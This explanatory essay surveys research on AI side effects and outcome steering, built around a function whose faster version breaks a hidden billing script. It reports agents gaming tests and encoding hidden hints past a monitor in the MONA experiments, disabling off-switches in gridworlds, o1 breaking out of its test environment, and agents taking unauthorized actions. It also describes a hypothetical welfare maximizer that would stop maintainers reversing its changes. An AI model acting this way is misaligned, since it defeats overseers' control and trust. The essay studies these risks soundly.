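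The frame problem is about predicting what stays the same, but an optimizer also needs a reason to keep things the same. A program could correctly predict that dropping the sort will send a bill to the wrong person, and still drop it because its objective doesn't include billing errors.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016), made this second difficulty a research topic under the name "negative side effects". A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes but that isn't part of its objective. In the paper's example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. The theorem about omitted values, described earlier, shows how bad the outcome can be when an objective leaves something out.

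### A penalty for lost options

Nobody can list every vase in advance, so researchers tried to penalize disruption in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. It would save the vase, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

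total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, and *s*′ is a *baseline* state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The function *d* measures how much worse *s* is than *s*′, and *β* is the weight given to *d*.

Their choice for *d* is *relative reachability*. Let *R*(*s*; *x*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. It is the expected value of *γ*^*n* under the agent's best plan, where *n* is the number of steps needed and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. It equals 1 if the agent is already in *x* and 0 if it can never get there. With *N* possible states,

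*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum covers every state *x*. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would treat both as equally bad.

We can apply this to `members(group)` by describing the world with two facts, whether the code sorts the names and whether the wrong person has received a bill, which gives four states. The agent can remove or restore the sort at any time, but nobody can unsend a bill. Setting *γ* to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, because each state's reachability is then 1 if the agent can reach it and 0 if it can't.

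| What the agent takes into account | States it can no longer reach | Penalty *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Only the code | None, since it can restore the sort | 0 |
| Code and bills, just after the edit | None, since it can restore the sort before the script runs | 0 |
| Code and bills, after the script runs | The two states without a wrong bill | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Suppose the reward is the number of milliseconds saved and *β* is 10. In the first two rows, dropping the sort scores 3, so the agent does it. In the third row, dropping the sort scores 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2, so the agent prefers the merge, which saves one millisecond, closes off no options and scores 1. The maintainers get what they wanted, but only if the agent knows about the billing script and looks ahead to when it runs.

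Krakovna and colleagues account for delayed effects by simulating what would happen if the agent took no further action, giving later steps less weight. With a discount of 1% a day, a script that runs after 30 days adds a penalty of 0.37, which is enough to keep the agent from dropping the sort. A script that runs after a year adds only 0.013, so dropping the sort scores about 2.87 and the agent drops it.

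### A penalty for changing what the agent could achieve

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) compare goals rather than states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

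Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

adjusted reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Both sums cover all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the scale expresses the penalty as a share of everything the agent could otherwise achieve. *λ* has the same role as *β*.

Turner and colleagues argue that goals tend to be connected. Paint spilled on a factory floor interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to mention. An agent that protects its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the right one. In their experiments, the auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to make an agent cautious.

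They tested the idea in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Their version of relative reachability compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted.

| Behavior to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
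| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then letting it break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The off-switch result explains why this penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent can achieve more if it avoids being shut down, so a penalty for losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working.

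### What would have happened otherwise?

Both penalties depend on the choice of baseline, and each obvious choice encourages some odd behavior. Krakovna and colleagues built a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. When the baseline was the world's starting state, agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. A coding agent that compared a project with Monday's version would likewise have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting an old file on Tuesday.

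If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent doesn't interfere with other people's changes, but it may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke, then put the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken without the agent. A coding agent could likewise fix a bug, collect its reward and then restore the bug.

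The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at *that step*. Krakovna and colleagues also adopted this baseline, and with it both penalties avoided the two problems. But the baseline has its own flaw, which they illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in it carries no penalty. An agent halfway through moving a database could face a similar problem. If stopping would lose the customers' data, losing it in some other way would carry no penalty.

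### Dependents the agent doesn't know about

The agents that had to look ahead in these experiments had a perfect model of their world, but software maintainers have nothing like that. An agent that doesn't know about the billing script is in the first row of the table above, where dropping the sort carries no penalty.

Random goals are little help here. They work when an action disturbs many goals at once, as spilling paint does, but dropping the sort disturbs hardly any. Programs can still list, count and email the members. Only the firm that charges the first person has a serious problem. Breakage under Hyrum's law often follows this pattern, so a general measure of impact will tend to rate it as minor.

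Both formulas also measure what the *agent* can still do. An agent with access to the code can put the sort back at any time, so it has lost almost nothing. The billing firm can't edit that code and may not know why its bills are wrong.

### Is doing nothing the only safe choice?

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, which can block harmless improvements. Suppose any new version of `members(group)` adds a permanent line to a log that nobody reads. The agent can't erase the line, so it can no longer reach any state without it. That rules out half of all states, the same share as sending a wrong bill. The merge now has a penalty of 0.5. Dropping the sort has a penalty of 0.75 if the bill goes out at once, because it causes both permanent changes.

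No value of *β* then gives the right answer. The agent prefers the merge to dropping the sort only if *β* is above 8, but it prefers the merge to doing nothing only if *β* is below 2. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That could solve the problem, but it again requires the ranking that a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

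Attainable utility preservation can also block wanted changes, because it penalizes an agent for improving things. In the gridworlds, agents with *λ* above 1 never finished their task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so its reward for success was 1 − *λ*, which is negative.

A broader objection is that consequences never stop. A faster reply changes when somebody leaves the office, which changes who she meets on the road. A rule against every action that might eventually contribute to harm would therefore forbid all action.

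This is a good argument against an absolute ban. It is weaker against a penalty, which weighs an action's effects against its benefits. Doing nothing also has unpredictable consequences, so unpredictability gives the agent no special reason to prefer inaction. Inaction can have predictable bad consequences too, as when maintainers leave a security hole open. Since most software updates break nothing for most dependents, an agent that always refused to act would give up a lot of useful work to prevent relatively few failures.

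### Side effects of language-model agents

The original methods required the agent to calculate how well it could pursue every auxiliary goal, which is impractical outside small simulations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents. It uses scores from other models and adjusts the size of the penalty as mistakes occur.

Researchers usually evaluate these agents by whether they finish the user's task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also measures how often they take unauthorized actions while carrying out ordinary, harmless requests. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program replays everything the agent did, checks whether it completed the task, and flags any change that isn't on the list. For example, an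 agent might answer a customer's email as requested and then comment on a related internal ticket without being asked.

The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, and the models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. The worst model did so in 25.9% and the best in 5.5%, although both completed most of their tasks. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The researchers had instructed the models to ask in such cases, but many guessed.

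The paper also reports unauthorized changes in 12.8% of *successful* runs. That figure is somewhat misleading, because every ambiguous task counts as successful whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The list of authorized changes is also deliberately strict. If only changes visible outside the workplace are counted, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

Telling agents to confirm actions before taking them reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models, but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13–17 percentage points. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes safeguards outside the model: labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and guards that block actions that are hard to reverse. The small models in that study didn't learn to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

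None of this would catch the failure in `members(group)`. The maintainers asked the agent to edit that function, so the edit is on the list of authorized changes, and it is easy to reverse. The harm occurs later, in a program the agent never touched. *Task Success Is Not Enough* leaves coding agents to future work and suggests checking which files they edit. That check would reveal unrelated edits, but not the effects of a requested edit on other programs.

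### Could somebody write down everything that counts as harm?

If general penalties can't supply the ranking, designers could try to write it out. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses *entropy*, written *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once somebody learns something else. Young's theorem is that if harm is defined by something outside the specification, then

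mutual information between specification and harm < *H*(harm).

Some uncertainty about what is harmful always remains, because harm is external and so involves information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would include all of that information.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Something can be external and still fully described. Suppose the maintainers think it equally likely that reordering the names would or wouldn't break the billing script, so their uncertainty is one bit. If the firm tells them the answer and they write it into the specification, the mutual information is also one bit. The gap is then zero, although the script is still outside the specification.

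Young also offers a conjecture based on disagreement about what "harm" means. In a hospital emergency, for instance, doctors may disagree about whether to treat one badly injured patient or five with moderate injuries. No specification can match everyone's view when people disagree. But the argument for the conjecture relies on a stronger claim, that uncertainty alone implies a gap, and the example of the billing firm shows that it doesn't.

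The weaker claim that specifications of harm are nearly always incomplete in practice still holds. The maintainers lack information about the billing script because it is private, but they could get some of it by asking. They also don't need a complete account of harm, because the optimizer needs only one more instruction, "keep the founder first", to choose well between the merge and dropping the sort. Young recommends that designers build systems that detect their own uncertainty and keep humans involved, which is sensible even without the theorem.

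### Filling the gaps from shared norms

People routinely manage with incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, replaces the robot in the vase example with a person hired to carry the boxes. Her contract pays her for each box and doesn't mention vases. She still walks around the vase, because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it, and because she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. Courts and customs supply them, so the employer doesn't have to anticipate every one.

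Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI agent needs to be able to work out what the people around it would consider wrong, and to count that against an action. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences, since a norm belongs to a community. They also explain why "minimize your impact" is a poor substitute. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, most people would want the carrier to knock over the vase if she had to, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

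The paper also draws on a lesson from economics that when an employer can measure only part of a job, rewarding that part strongly makes people neglect the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. A weaker reward can produce better work overall. The maintainers could therefore treat any time of 11 milliseconds or less as equally good, so that the optimizer would gain nothing by changing the order of the names to save two more milliseconds.

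Relying on norms is more promising than a general penalty, because norms already contain rough rankings of what matters. But programmers don't all share the same norms. Linux kernel developers generally restore old behavior when its loss disrupts a user's work, while many compiler developers expect users to fix code that relied on behavior the standard didn't guarantee. An agent has to learn which norm applies to its project. It also can't learn from norms that a private billing script exists, but if it knows it might be missing something, norms can guide its response, such as mentioning the new order in its report or suggesting a gradual release.

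### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The leading AI companies have written guidance that is closer to this approach than to a formula. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in details their instructions omit while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

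OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI now asks models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and to follow relevant social and professional norms.

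The revision also made the control of side effects a "user-level" principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this, although he reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice. A new rule that users can't override requires models to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The Spec also warns against the opposite mistakes of following instructions only literally and privately deciding what somebody "really" wants.

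Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, et al., 2026), relies even more on judgment. It compares the model Anthropic wants to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. It puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. When an action might do harm, Anthropic wants Claude to consider how likely the harm is, whether it would happen anyway, and how severe and reversible it would be.

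For `members(group)`, a lot depends on what counts as foreseeable. An agent can foresee that somebody may rely on an order that has stayed the same for years, even if it can't foresee a private billing script. That is enough reason to tell the maintainers that the faster version changes the order, and to offer the merge as a slower alternative.

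## Does skilled software work require steering events beyond the code?

An agent that warns the maintainers about a new order of names has to think about people who appear nowhere in the code. A larger worry about AI starts from the same fact. If good software work depends on effects outside the program, an AI that becomes very good at software may also become good at controlling those effects. *Outcome steering* means choosing actions for their predicted effects on the world, beyond the code or document that the agent is producing. The argument goes like this:

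1. Whether a software change is good depends partly on its effects outside the contract.
2. A highly capable engineer must therefore foresee those effects and choose among them.
3. Choosing among effects on the world is outcome steering.
4. Effects pass from one dependent to the next with no natural boundary, so the steering has no natural boundary either.
5. An AI that is highly capable at software will therefore steer outcomes without a natural boundary.

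No author seems to link Hyrum's law to AI risk explicitly, although the search was not exhaustive. The list above combines a first premise from engineers with others that are close to claims by writers on AI risk.

The argument creates a dilemma. An optimizer that cares only about the contract drops the sort from `members(group)` without seeing the damage this does. An agent that cares about every consequence would avoid that damage, but its goal has no limit. After protecting the billing script, it would have reason to look into the customers the script bills, and then into what those customers do with their money.

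*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a reason to distrust both kinds of agent. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimizes it hard. The paper argues that developers can't fully translate their intent into a formal objective, and that training adds errors even when the objective is good. A formula for "everyone's welfare" would leave something out, just as a contract leaves out the billing script.

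### Why capability might bring steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would be lethally dangerous. Their companion website divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering toward particular results. In the site's *Resources for Chapter 3*, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes and adapts when circumstances change, even if it feels nothing.

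In a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares defends the link between capability and wanting. Long projects run into surprises, and finishing one requires returning to the same target after each surprise instead of drifting toward a new aim. In Soares's view, doing this well and wanting the target are "two sides of the same coin". We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

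The essay adds that the target may differ from the one the trainers intended. Evolution favored humans who left many descendants, but humans wanted good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A system that is good at removing obstacles could also treat a person trying to shut it down as an obstacle.

Some software work does require steering events beyond the code. An agent that spends a week moving customer records to new servers has to recover from failed copies and full disks without losing sight of the task. But its target can be narrow, such as having every record on the new servers and every test passing. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model went well beyond its assigned task, but did so to complete it. This is evidence that capable agents persist,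 but much weaker evidence that they come to care about whatever depends on their code far downstream.

Wanting a result also doesn't have to override everything else. A later review of Soares's essay suggests three ways to avoid this. An AI could also want to act with integrity, and care about that more than the result when the two conflict. Its goals could have a form that never makes betraying people attractive. Or people could decline to build AIs that pursue long projects on their own.

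Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a different reason to expect steering. The essay compares tool AIs, which only compute answers for people to use, with agent AIs, which act. An agent can imitate a tool by only answering, so given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than the tool and will sometimes do better. Gwern also argues that an algorithm and its environment are layers with no hard boundary between them, and that an algorithm that can model and control more layers can achieve more. Even Google Maps, which only gives directions, changes traffic because drivers follow them.

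If an agent can edit only `members(group)`, it has to choose between the 11-millisecond merge and the 9-millisecond version that breaks the billing script. If it can also contact the billing firm, it can suggest that the script find the founder by joining date, then drop the sort once the script is fixed. The call then takes 9 milliseconds and the bills are correct. An agent that could edit the firm's script directly would reach the same result sooner.

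This is the best support for the fourth premise, because each extension of the agent's reach improves its result even if its only goal is a faster call. But somebody has to grant the access each extension requires. Google's infrastructure teams, for example, may repair other teams' code, but only within the company. That limit is set by convention, but it can still be enforced.

### Predicting a breakage is different from accepting it

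The second premise treats foreseeing effects and choosing among them as the same thing. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains why they differ. Trainers can score predictions against what happens, and with the right scoring rule, an AI does best by reporting its real beliefs.

Suppose an agent believes there is an 80% chance that dropping the sort will break a dependent. If its reward equals the probability it gave to whatever then happened, an honest report earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. A report of 100% earns 0.8, so the agent learns to exaggerate. The usual remedy is to reward the *logarithm* of the probability:

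| Reported chance of breakage | Average reward with logarithmic scoring |
|---|---|
| 60% | −0.59 |
| 80% (honest) | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.93 |

Good predictors with the same information therefore tend to reach the same answer, but they have no similar reason to agree on what to do about it. A bank and a hobbyist can both accept the 80% estimate and reasonably make different choices, because a wrong bill matters more to the bank.

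Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or acts as if it combined probabilities with a *utility function*, which expresses how different outcomes trade off. The theorem allows a utility function to cover the whole future or only the speed of one software function, so it can't show that a capable engineer has wide-ranging goals.

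Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without steering events and would have no lasting goals. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

In their account, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it gains one if its designers count mistakes about cats twice.

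A Scientist AI could act as a *guardrail* for a coding agent by estimating the chance that a proposed change would do harm. Suppose the maintainers ask, "If we drop the sort, will any dependent charge the wrong person?" and it estimates a 5% chance. The guardrail would block the change if the threshold were 1% and allow it if the threshold were 10%. The preference for one result over the other comes from whoever set the threshold. That person also had to decide that wrong bills count as harm and slow replies don't. People still weigh the outcomes, but they do it in advance, in a form that others can inspect.

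A user could undo this separation by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to screen questions and answers. They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that prediction can be kept separate from steering. To predict the physical world well, a system may need to plan experiments, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change course. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critique of their book, replies that this shows only that systems that can't act will make some predictions less accurately. A weather model that can run experiments may be more accurate than one that can't, but it still doesn't control the weather.

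The reply is sound, but it is harder to apply to software, where the most informative experiment is often to change the behavior for a few users and see who complains. If the billing firm is one of those users, the experiment causes it to send a wrong bill. The predictor can still let a person decide whether to run the experiment, and that person may accept a less accurate forecast to avoid that risk.

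### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

An agent may need to know a lot about the world to edit one function well. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals, and uses machine translation as an example. An ideal translator would understand chemistry, sport and human motives, but its task would still be to turn one piece of text into another. Its developers never had to define translation formally, because the training data and the measures of success kept it on the task.

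Drexler expects advanced AI to consist largely of such services rather than a single agent with its own plans. Developers normally limit a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Strong optimization can help enforce these limits, because effort spent on anything else makes the system less efficient at its task.

A coding service on this model might have learned that billing scripts often charge the first person on a list. It would return a faster version of `members(group)` with a warning that such scripts may depend on the list's order, and take no further action. This example answers the third premise because the service uses knowledge of effects in the world to improve its product without acting to cause them.

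Deciding which effects to put in the note is difficult. Drexler suggests training models to predict what people would approve of, using news, fiction, legal records and other accounts of people judging each other's actions. Such a model could predict that people would dislike a wrong bill, but not that a private script will send one, because predicting approval of an event is a different task from predicting the event. Drexler also warns that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Most library updates are closer to the self-driving case, but a change to the software that finds addresses for much of the internet may be closer to the tasks with broad effects.

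Advice can also steer events. Suppose the service's reward is the number of milliseconds its advice actually saves. Suppose also that the maintainers are 40% likely to accept the three-millisecond improvement if the service describes the billing risk honestly, and 90% likely if it plays the risk down (both percentages are invented). The average reward is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the honest advice and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the misleading advice, so training favors the misleading advice.

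Drexler's solution is to reward advice for the result it would have *if* somebody followed it. Both notes then earn 3, so the service has no incentive to manipulate the maintainers. But the result still has to include the wrong bills, or the service will confidently recommend dropping the sort. Drexler adds that competition may favor systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

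Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for long-range plans of their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize

reward now + *γ* × next reward + *γ*² × the reward after that + …,

where *γ* is again a discount factor. The agent therefore learns to set up rewards that it will collect later. MONA trains it to maximize

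reward now + approval now.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The agent can still do work that takes many steps, but the overseer provides the foresight, so the agent has little reason to learn plans that she wouldn't understand.

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were too easy, such as a set that all had the same answer, and its code passed them without solving the problem. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for rewards earned in the coding step, which removed the benefit of writing easy tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but did better on a hidden set of good ones.

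This shows that an agent can do multi-step software work better when its training doesn't reward it for the eventual score. The task had only two steps, though, and MONA doesn't help when a single step does all the harm. Dropping the sort is such a step, and an overseer who has never heard of the billing script will approve it.

Hyrum's law also creates a drawback for MONA's requirement that the overseer's approval not depend on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this requirement with a model that had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then judge them. When they based approval on how a fixed copy of the model later judged the rewritten applications, the model learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its rewrites.

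But maintainers learn about hidden dependents from what happens after a change. An overseer who sees a wrong bill can learn to be more careful about order, and she can pass that lesson on to the agent through her approval. The training can't simply lower the agent's score whenever a customer complains. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method also gives up good strategies that no human would foresee, and they didn't recommend it for the AI systems of early 2025.

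### Do procedures remove the steering or move it?

Human engineers don't have a model of the whole world either. Cloudflare's engineers didn't foresee that their DNS change would make switches restart, but they could reverse it. Under the Beyoncé Rule, Google's infrastructure engineers can rely on other teams' tests instead of imagining every use of their code.

The second premise is therefore too strong. A skilled engineer has to foresee *some* effects and recognize when she might be missing others. For the rest, she can rely on other people to object and on being able to undo the change. An AI agent could work under the same rules with no goal beyond completing its task and following those rules.

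But the rules reflect choices between outcomes. The Linux kernel developers' rule favors existing users, while many compiler developers favor the written standard. An agent that follows either group's rules doesn't have to decide whose losses matter, because the group has already decided. Procedures limit what the agent has to want by moving much of the steering to the institution around it.

That move is still worth making, because people who dislike a rule can argue about it, as kernel developers did when one program's misuse of a feature held back everyone else. An institution also rarely searches every possible action for the one that scores best. Drexler similarly argues that a system of rational AI agents need not behave like a single agent maximizing one goal. In design work, he sees human oversight as a source of value rather than a delay, because finding out what people want is part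 of the job.

The protection weakens if people stop exercising judgment. Gwern gives the example of drivers who follow GPS directions until they can no longer tell when the directions are wrong. Reviewers who see hundreds of good changes may approve the next one without reading it. If agents write the changes, the tests and the reviews, the limits hold only as long as agents can't rewrite the procedure, so an agent that may change `members(group)` shouldn't also be able to lower the standard for releasing the change.

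### When changes come faster than complaints

These procedures also assume that dependents have time to respond. Suppose a customer complains 30 days after a harmful change. If the maintainers make one change a month, they have about one to check, but if agents make 100 changes a day, there are 3,000. Maintainers can find the harmful one in about 12 rounds by testing the version in the middle and ruling out half of the remaining changes each time. However, somebody has to run the program that failed in each round, and the billing script is on another firm's computer. By then, later changes may also rely on the harmful one, which makes it harder to undo.

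Dependents have a similar problem. At the 2.3% rate of behavioral breaks in the Java study described earlier, a program that takes 12 updates a year would break about once every four years, while one that takes 1,000 would break 23 times a year. The comparison is rough, since each smaller update would probably break less.

Competition tempts companies to remove the people who slow work down. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. Suppose an agent writes a change in 10 minutes and a person reviews it in 30. Even an infinitely fast agent would cut the total only from 40 minutes to 30. To go much faster, the company has to shorten the review or skip it. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a high-speed trading firm, as a warning. Such firms can't have many people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, losses can mount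 before anyone understands the problem.

Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside the loop without slowing it down. He limits this claim to basic research, which doesn't affect the world directly. Applications do, and he expects many of them to need extensive human involvement. The same distinction suggests a compromise for software, in which agents could edit and test code thousands of times a day while the version that outsiders use changes once a month, with notice.

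People whose programs depend on the software can use agents too, and if an agent can repair a broken program within an hour, maintainers can move faster. But the agent can't help until somebody notices the failure. If the billing script runs once a month, a day of careful monitoring will find nothing wrong. Maintainers have to release slowly enough for important failures to be noticed, including this one, which may go unnoticed until a customer reads an invoice.

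### Four agents and one function

The choice between the two halves of the dilemma looks less stark when applied to `members(group)`. Each of these agents receives the same request to make the call faster:

| Agent | What it must know | What it wants | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the contract | The documentation and how long each version takes | The fastest permitted version | Drops the sort |
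| Preserves observed behavior | How the old version behaves, and which differences count | A faster version that otherwise looks the same | Merges the sorted records |
| Asks | Which changes might matter, and who has the authority to decide | A faster version that those people have accepted | Describes both options and waits |
| Maximizes everyone's welfare | Every dependent, what each needs, and how to compare their interests | The best outcome for all of them | Whatever it calculates is best, including actions outside the code |

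The contract-obeying agent needs the least knowledge, but it leaves the wrong person to deal with the consequences. Its behavior is easy to predict, which is an advantage if dependents have read the documentation and tested their code against it, but in the example they haven't.

The preserving agent protects the billing script without knowing that it exists. It doesn't have to care about anybody's bills, so avoiding hidden damage doesn't always require wide-ranging goals. But somebody still has to tell the agent which differences matter, including the merge's extra memory use. It would also preserve bugs and security holes as carefully as useful behavior.

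The agent that asks can do better than either, but only if it asks about the right things. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody relies on the order, and that breaking their work would be as bad as losing 100 milliseconds. Dropping the sort saves two milliseconds more than merging, but its expected harm is equivalent to 0.05 × 100 = 5 milliseconds, so without more information the agent should merge. If it could find out for certain whether anybody relies on the order, it would drop the sort 95% of the time and save an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 milliseconds more than by always merging. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it is less of a burden than losing 1.9 milliseconds.

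An agent can't ask about every observable behavior, so it needs a rough idea of which ones people care about. Drexler suggests it should ask when it expects people to be concerned and isn't sure they would approve. To do this, the agent has to weigh outcomes to some extent, as the argument from Hyrum's law implies, but that doesn't give it a reason to control them. The maintainers can also give a wrong answer, because they don't know about the billing script either. They may have to announce the change and wait for the firm to object.

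The welfare-maximizing agent would do best if it knew everything and measured welfare correctly. It might contact the firm, repair the script and then drop the sort. It might also decide that the firm's customers would be better off if the script stayed broken. It would not treat any boundary in the code as a reason against leaving the script broken, and it would consider the maintainers' wishes only as one more fact about people's welfare.

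The welfare maximizer would sometimes ask questions too, since answers help it to predict. But when it feels sure, it has no reason to wait for permission, and if the maintainers try to reverse its change, it has a reason to stop them. The asking agent still waits when it feels sure, because it wants the people responsible to make the decision. A skilled human engineer is closer to the asking agent. She knows a lot about the world beyond her code, but when her change might break another firm's billing script, she doesn't log in to that firm's computers and fix it herself.
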